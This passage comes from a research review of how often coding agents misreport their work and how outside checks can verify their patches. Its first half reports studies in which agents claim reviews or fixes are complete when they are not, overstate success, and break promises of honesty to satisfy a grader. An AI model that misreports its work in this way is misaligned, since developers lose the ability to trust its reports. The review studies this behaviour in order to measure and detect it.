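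Smyth and colleagues also tested delegation, in which the main agent hands parts of the review to helper agents and combines their findings. Six models did every task twice, once required to use helpers and once forbidden to. With helpers, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Delegation also lowered the share of all runs that misled the user from 46% to about 31%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, that share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the reports were even less likely to mention the gaps.

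These rates do not apply to agent work in general. The researchers designed large, demanding collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Fixing a bug also rarely requires opening every file. The nearest equivalent in a repair report is a claim such as "I checked every place that uses this function", which an agent can make after checking only some of those places.

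### Reports that admit failure

A report of failure may deserve more trust than a report of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build and improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the builders' own records. They counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it, so a failure on hidden tests was not enough.

The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports of completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but it had never run the version it submitted. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. With so few reports, a true rate of up to about 13% is still compatible with that result, but the pattern fits the idea that when agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate their success.

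Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, used a different definition of an overclaim and found few. Four coding agents worked on small web services, sometimes with a page of rules that Dhuri had written. Dhuri counted an overclaim when an agent reported completion but its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Of 209 completion claims, 11 were overclaims, all made by OpenAI's Codex CLI in the same four repositories.

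Those 11 reports were not clearly false. The rules required agents to make a special key mandatory for any request that might arrive twice, so that a payment, for example, could not go through twice. They also required agents to do exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI made the key mandatory for operations where the task had not requested it, and the hidden tests never supplied one. Codex CLI's own tests passed, and its first report in each of the four repositories mentioned the new requirement. The reports described the work fairly accurately, but the hidden tests were based on a different interpretation of what the work should have been.

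### Why the rates differ so much

Another analysis of real coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of them. The studies give very different impressions partly because they count different things:

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews that hid or denied the gap | 55% of 1,140 runs |
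| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of 435 reports |
| Wang and colleagues | Reports that the record contradicted | 15% of 61 reports |
| Dhuri | Completion claims with fewer than half of the hidden tests passed | 5% of 209 claims |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe misrepresentation of success | About 2% of 8,600 sessions |

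The 55% for OverclaimBench is lower than the 80.4% above because it includes runs that opened every file. The gap between the 37% and the 2% is probably due to severity, since a miscounted to-do list makes a report unfaithful but few people would call it severe. The artificial nature of benchmarks cannot explain this gap because both figures come from real sessions.

The rates also depend on the tasks. In OverclaimBench, an agent must open hundreds of files before it can honestly report "complete", and it can stop early without seeing an error. Dhuri's main application files had at most 123 lines, and Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before every report. Dhuri's measure also does not count a false statement about the work if the code passes most of the tests. A developer cannot use any one of these rates to predict how often an agent's report of a bug fix will be wrong.

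### Does training reward apparent success?

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. If a confident report can by itself raise the score, training makes such reports more common, whether or not the work is complete. An honest report of unfinished work may even score lower than a false claim of completion. Smyth and colleagues add that harder tasks strengthen this incentive, because they take more effort to complete but no more effort to report as complete.

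According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. That may have helped, but it did not solve the problem in general. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

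Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide experimental evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader wants. They used early and late versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set described the reverse. Each copy then faced tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

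| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed little. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, made the model keep its promise in most cases.

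The experiment supports one step of the explanation, that reinforcement learning can produce a model that follows its grader over its developers. It did not test ordinary work reports or the released version of o3. Højmark and colleagues found that the trend was stronger on some tests than on others.

Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes the same behaviour from personal experience. Greenblatt writes that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. A grader would also have the most trouble telling real from apparent success on these tasks, so the pattern fits the explanation, but one person's experience cannot establish the cause.

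Smyth and colleagues offer a second account that also involves training but needs no faulty grader. If the training tasks were easy enough, the model may always have done the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from reporting it finished. Once the work became tedious, a model that had learned only to report completion would behave differently from one that had learned to finish the task. They did not test either account.

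### Lost context and misreading

An agent may also make a false claim because it no longer has the relevant evidence. In a long run, the harness may have replaced old tool results with a summary by the time the model writes its report. None of these studies measured how often this leads to a false report.

Running out of context is unlikely to explain most of the OverclaimBench results. The researchers sized every set of files to fit in the context of each proprietary model they tested, and the largest set took up 76% of the smallest of those contexts. Lost information could matter more when an agent delegates, because it has to rely on its helpers' accounts of what they read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. But the GPT-5.6 models misled the user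 in more than 90% of incomplete reviews even when they worked alone.

There are clear individual cases of agents misreading tool output. In one SWE-chat session, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which recorded that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

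Smyth and colleagues saw a subtler form of false report when they gave a model a single file containing a defective proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model seems to have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected instead of the one in the file. An agent could make a similar mistake when reviewing code that closely resembles a standard solution.

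Misreading cannot easily explain claims about files that never entered the context, and misreported observations made up only 13.3% of the challenged claims in SWE-chat. Random misreading or forgetting should also sometimes make an agent report less success than it had. One AgentSWE report did contain such an error, giving a score of zero for a task that had scored 36 and 22 in earlier rounds, but it also left out four tasks on which the agent had made things worse. The one-sided errors in AgentSWE and the high rates on tedious tasks favour an explanation based on training, though the evidence for it is still indirect. The causes can also combine. When an agent has lost part of its evidence and has to fill the gap, training may make a claim of success the most likely way to fill it.

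### What developers' own tests measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, reports these shares of dishonest summaries:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
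|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |

The rate on the summary test has fallen steeply, but the same model, Fable 5, falsely claimed a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. The two tests probably measure different abilities. The summary test requires the model to describe failures that appear in its session, while OverclaimBench requires it to recognize that it never opened some files, when no tool result indicates this.

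Other statements in the cards are harder to compare. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding sessions. In a later card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That finding concerns instructions to assert something the model knows to be false, and an ordinary bug report contains no such instructions.

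It is unclear whether false reports are becoming rarer in everyday work. The figures from OverclaimBench and the system cards do not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of real sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised. But that share could grow even as false reports become less common, if other problems decline faster.

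## Checks made outside the agent

A detector such as FaithDetector compares a work report with the record of the run, but a report that matches its record can still describe a wrong patch. An outside check tests the patch itself. If 60% of an agent's patches are right and the agent reports every one as a fix, a developer who reads such a report should still put the chance of a real fix at 60%. Passing a check that the agent neither writes nor judges can raise that figure.

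### What a checker's verdict is worth

Take a checker that accepts 90% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 patches:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Rejected | 6 | 32 | 38 |

The checker accepts 62 patches, and 87% of those are right. In general, if a share p of patches is right and the checker accepts a share τ of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted patches that are right is

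pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

The same checker does much less for a weaker agent. If only 20% of the patches are right, the share rises to just 53%.

With one attempt per bug, the developer now gets a correct patch for 54% of bugs instead of 60%, because the checker also rejects some correct patches. Further attempts can make up for this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for an agent that tries again after each rejection. In this example, the chance of getting a correct, accepted patch within N attempts is 87% × (1 − 0.38ᴺ). That is 75% for two attempts and 82% for three, and it never exceeds 87%.

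This assumes that all bugs are equally hard. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics, where a small Llama model solved problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have produced a right answer to 96% of them. The figure based on the model's actual success rates was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### When the checker shares the agent's mistakes

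The rate f depends on which wrong patches the checker is given. Suppose most of the agent's wrong patches come from misreading bug reports, and the checker tends to misread them in the same way. If it accepts 80% of the wrong patches, it passes 86 of the 100, and only 63% of those are right. At 90%, it accepts right and wrong patches at the same rate, so its verdict doesn't help tell them apart.

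Adding a second checker with the original rates, and requiring both to accept, raises the share of correct patches from 87% to 97% if the two make mistakes independently, but leaves it at 87% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Google in which an agent and its reviewer, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro, misread a bug report in the same way. The report asked for amounts without decimals only when a user chose to "burn" points, but the agent's patch removed the decimals everywhere. The reviewer accepted the patch because the description it had written of a correct fix didn't limit the change to that situation either.

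Different models can also share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra judgements did help on graduate-level science questions.

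A checker's error rate can also change when the agent gets a better model. On short programming problems, the same original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, a stronger model whose mistakes were harder to detect.

### Rerunning the tests in a clean copy

The simplest outside check applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the project's own tests, as SWE-bench's grading script does. The result doesn't depend on what the agent reported, on any test it edited or on files that exist only in its working copy.

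Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, used this kind of check on Passerine, a ReAct agent with five main commands for reading, searching, editing, testing and finishing. Passerine ends a run by declaring success or failure, but the evaluation program runs the bug's tests regardless. The researchers gave it 178 past bugs, with 20 runs per bug and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model. They then compared the passing patches with the developers' fixes by hand:

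| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | At least one patch passed the tests | At least one patch was equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Automatic checks for memory errors, data races and similar faults | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A detector of tests that fail in certain orders | 50 | 68% | 24% |

The gap in the last row is large because each check ran the tests in only one order, so a patch could pass by removing the problem in that order alone. A clean rerun makes the test result trustworthy, but it doesn't improve the tests.

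Sometimes the rerun produces no result. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a patch to the web framework Django that used a name without importing it. The test program calls the faulty function at startup, so it crashed before reaching either of the two tests. The agent claimed a fix anyway. A checker therefore has to count a missing result as a failure, as SWE-bench does.

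### Confirming that the test fails first

Running a test on the original code reveals whether it would have passed without the fix.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, studied the checks that agents chose to run during 643 attempts at 110 tasks. They saved the code as it stood at each check and separated the agent's test files from its changes to the program. They then repeated the check on the original code, the agent's version and the developers' fix. A check is good evidence if it fails on the original and passes on the other two.

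Of the 2,548 passing checks that could be compared in this way, 46.0% gave no valid evidence about the bug, usually because they would have passed before the fix too. In 23.8% of the ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch after seeing only passes that gave no valid evidence.

Xu and Wu also told some agents when a passing test had also passed on the original code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this lowered the share of such submissions by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to think about the evidence, less than the 10 points they had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The number of bugs fixed did not measurably change. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder alone lowered the share by 7.5 points, and the extra information had no detectable further effect. The replay may therefore be more useful to whoever has to rely on the patch than to the agent.

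A test that fails before the patch and passes after it can still accept a wrong fix. Gao's clearest example is another Django bug, in which calling `flush` on an output object did not flush the underlying output. The developers' test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text and then checked that the underlying output had been flushed at some point. A patch by the model Qwen3-Coder left `flush` broken and made every write flush the output instead. The test failed on the original code and passed on both the correct fix and this patch. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then called `flush`, the patch failed. The patch also broke output objects that can write but have no `flush` method.

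### Static analysis

Static analysis checks code against a set of rules without running it. Tools range from linters, such as SWE-agent's, to more thorough analyzers. The agent's reading of the bug report can't influence the rules, but they also don't describe what the program is meant to do.

Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, measured what such tools add to a ReAct agent at Meta. The agent starts from a failing test, which an automatic system has detected and traced to a recent change where possible. It has 15 tools and uses Llama models, including one trained to write edits. On 123 past failures in 15 programming languages, the researchers varied the feedback that the agent received after its edits:

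| Feedback | Solved in one run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Tests | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

Tests helped much more than static analysis, and using both instead of tests alone changed the result by only two tasks. Meta chose the combination for production because fewer runs ended in errors, 0.2% instead of 1.0%. But the tests that provided the feedback also decided the score, so the task counts measure plausible patches, which pass the tests but may not be correct.

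### A second model as reviewer

A language model can compare a patch with the bug report, which a static analyser cannot do. Meta added a model that judges whether an engineer would accept the patch. Google tried two designs. In one, a reviewer model reads the bug report and the agent's whole run. In the other, a model first describes a correct fix, based on the bug report and the original files, and the reviewer uses that description to judge the patch and the test results.

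The published results can go straight into the formula for a checker's verdict. "Right" means acceptable to engineers at Meta and passing a hidden test at Google:

| Reviewer | Right before review | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 81% | 61% | 29% |
| Google, reading the whole run | 19% | about 100% | 93% | 20% |
| Google, with a description of the fix | 19% | 76% | 42% | 30% |

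None of these reviewers is close to the one in the worked example. Meta's reviewer is more useful for its rejections, since 72 of the 83 patches it rejected were bad, but it let through 115 of the 187 bad patches.

Google's reviewer accepted almost everything when it read the agent's whole run. The agent's arguments may have persuaded it, although the other design also had the description of the fix to work from. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes another way to keep the reviewer independent. A model first infers what problem the patch addresses from the patch and the run, without seeing the bug report, and then compares its answer with the report. The run still contains the agent's thoughts, so the reviewer is not fully independent. *SelfHeal*, by Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026), gives the critic its own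 ReAct loop, with web search and a set of rules for fixes, so it can gather evidence as well as read a patch.

### Right facts and wrong verdicts

A reviewer that reads test results has to state what happened, decide what it means, and claim no more than the results support. Gao tested these abilities separately by giving models the records of finished checks. In one set of 50 responses from Qwen3, 40 stated the facts correctly, but only 32 of those reached the right verdict. In the other eight of the 40, the model declined to give a verdict although it had the facts it needed.

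The opposite also happened in another experiment, where two models had to give 128 responses about 16 checks. They delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, but 16 of these responses misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the record covered, which left 95 without errors. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

Gao repeated the questions many times on a few tasks, so these figures aren't general error rates. They suggest, though, that a reviewer should return the test result and its scope separately from any conclusion about the bug.

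### Trained verifiers that choose among patches

When an agent makes several attempts, a verifier can rank the patches instead of accepting or rejecting each one. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained two kinds of verifier and used them to choose among 26 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified. One was a testing agent that wrote tests for each bug and preferred the patches that passed most of them. The other ran no code and estimated the probability that a patch was right by reading the task, the record of the attempt and the patch.

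| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Choice by reading | 42.8% |
| Choice by tests | 43.7% |
| Both verifiers combined | 51.0% |
| At least one right patch among the 26 | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone stopped improving at about 43%, but their weaknesses differed. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the written tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. A few tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The verifier that read the run could separate patches with equal test results, but it relied partly on the agent's account of its work. Its score fell to 37.6% when it was given only the patch. In one failed run that it judged correct, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

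The combined method first keeps the patches that the reading verifier ranks highest, then uses the tests to choose among them. This limits the damage a bad test can do.

Newer verifiers have done better. *SWE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict a test report without running the tests. Using these predictions to choose among eight attempts raised its agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%. The R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4% with attempts from the same agent. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) scores 16 patches per task against criteria written for the task's repository.

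### Declining to answer

A system can also raise the share of correct patches by not attempting bugs it will probably fail to fix. Cambronero and colleagues call this *abstention*. Before the agent starts, a small model reads only the bug report and estimates whether the agent will succeed. It is instructed to favour reports that describe a clear problem, point to the relevant code and suggest a small fix. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt the bug.

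The researchers combined abstention with the reviewer that had a description of the fix. They tested the combination on 174 bugs that Google employees had reported, with 20 runs for each bug. In the stricter versions, only patches with a high confidence score from the reviewer got through:

| Filter | Bugs with a patch to show | Chance that a shown patch is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
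| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention and reviewer's yes or no | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention and top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention and top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% |

A patch that passes the strictest filters is almost five times as likely to be correct as an unfiltered one, but these filters also reject many correct fixes. If Google's developers were shown one patch per bug, they would get about 20 correct patches out of 174 without filters and about 6 out of 12 with the strictest ones. Abstention alone let through only about 17 of the 47 bugs that the agent had fixed at least once in its 20 runs.

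Google also used the reviewer in a live deployment on 198 crashes caused by missing values in Java programs. The crash reports are generated automatically and always include a stack trace, so the system tried to fix every crash. Among patches that passed the build and the existing tests, 38% were acceptable to a code owner or, if no owner had reviewed the patch, to the researchers. Among those with scores in the top tenth, 62% were acceptable.

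### Human review

A human reviewer can know things that aren't in the repository. For example, one of Meta's engineers pointed out that a patch would have removed a setting that a running program still used.

From February to April 2025, Meta's agent published 1,589 patches that had passed the original failing test, the model reviewer and the company's wider automatic tests. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, or 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

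The other reviewed patches weren't all wrong. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Meta then added a step that runs the test before the agent starts, to confirm that it fails reliably. Another 19 described partly correct patches that engineers had found useful as a starting point.

Human judgement varies too, as METR found when maintainers rejected human patches that their projects had already accepted. Meta's reviewers also get a link to the agent's run, which helps them understand the patch but exposes them to the same confident explanations that can mislead a model.

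### What the checks cost

**False rejections.** A strict filter can reject most correct patches. When Google's agent had produced a correct patch, the reviewer's yes-or-no judgement accepted it 54% of the time, and the top-tenth rule accepted it 16% of the time. Iyengar found that, with one attempt per task, a verifier lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Sending false rejections back to the agent also does harm, as Cuadron and Gupta found with false "verification failed" messages.

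**Compute.** In Xu and Wu's study, replaying the checks on the original code took a median of 11 seconds per run. Choosing among patches takes far more compute, since the R2E-Gym result required 26 attempts per task and several runs of the testing agent. Extra tests can be a better use of compute than extra patches. With 16 attempts, the score was 47.6%. Five more attempts raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) saves compute by scoring the agent's next action and generating alternatives only at steps that seem to need them.

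Meta's engineers reviewed about three patches for every one they merged. A stricter filter isn't always the best way to use reviewers' time. For 50 Google bugs that came with a test reproducing the fault, half of the patches that passed the test were acceptable, and filtering by the strictest reviewers raised that share to between 62% and 65%. Showing developers four of the passing patches gave them at least one acceptable fix 74% of the time, but they had to read all four. At Meta, about a fifth of the patches were never reviewed, and some engineers who opened one replied that they didn't know the code well enough to judge it.
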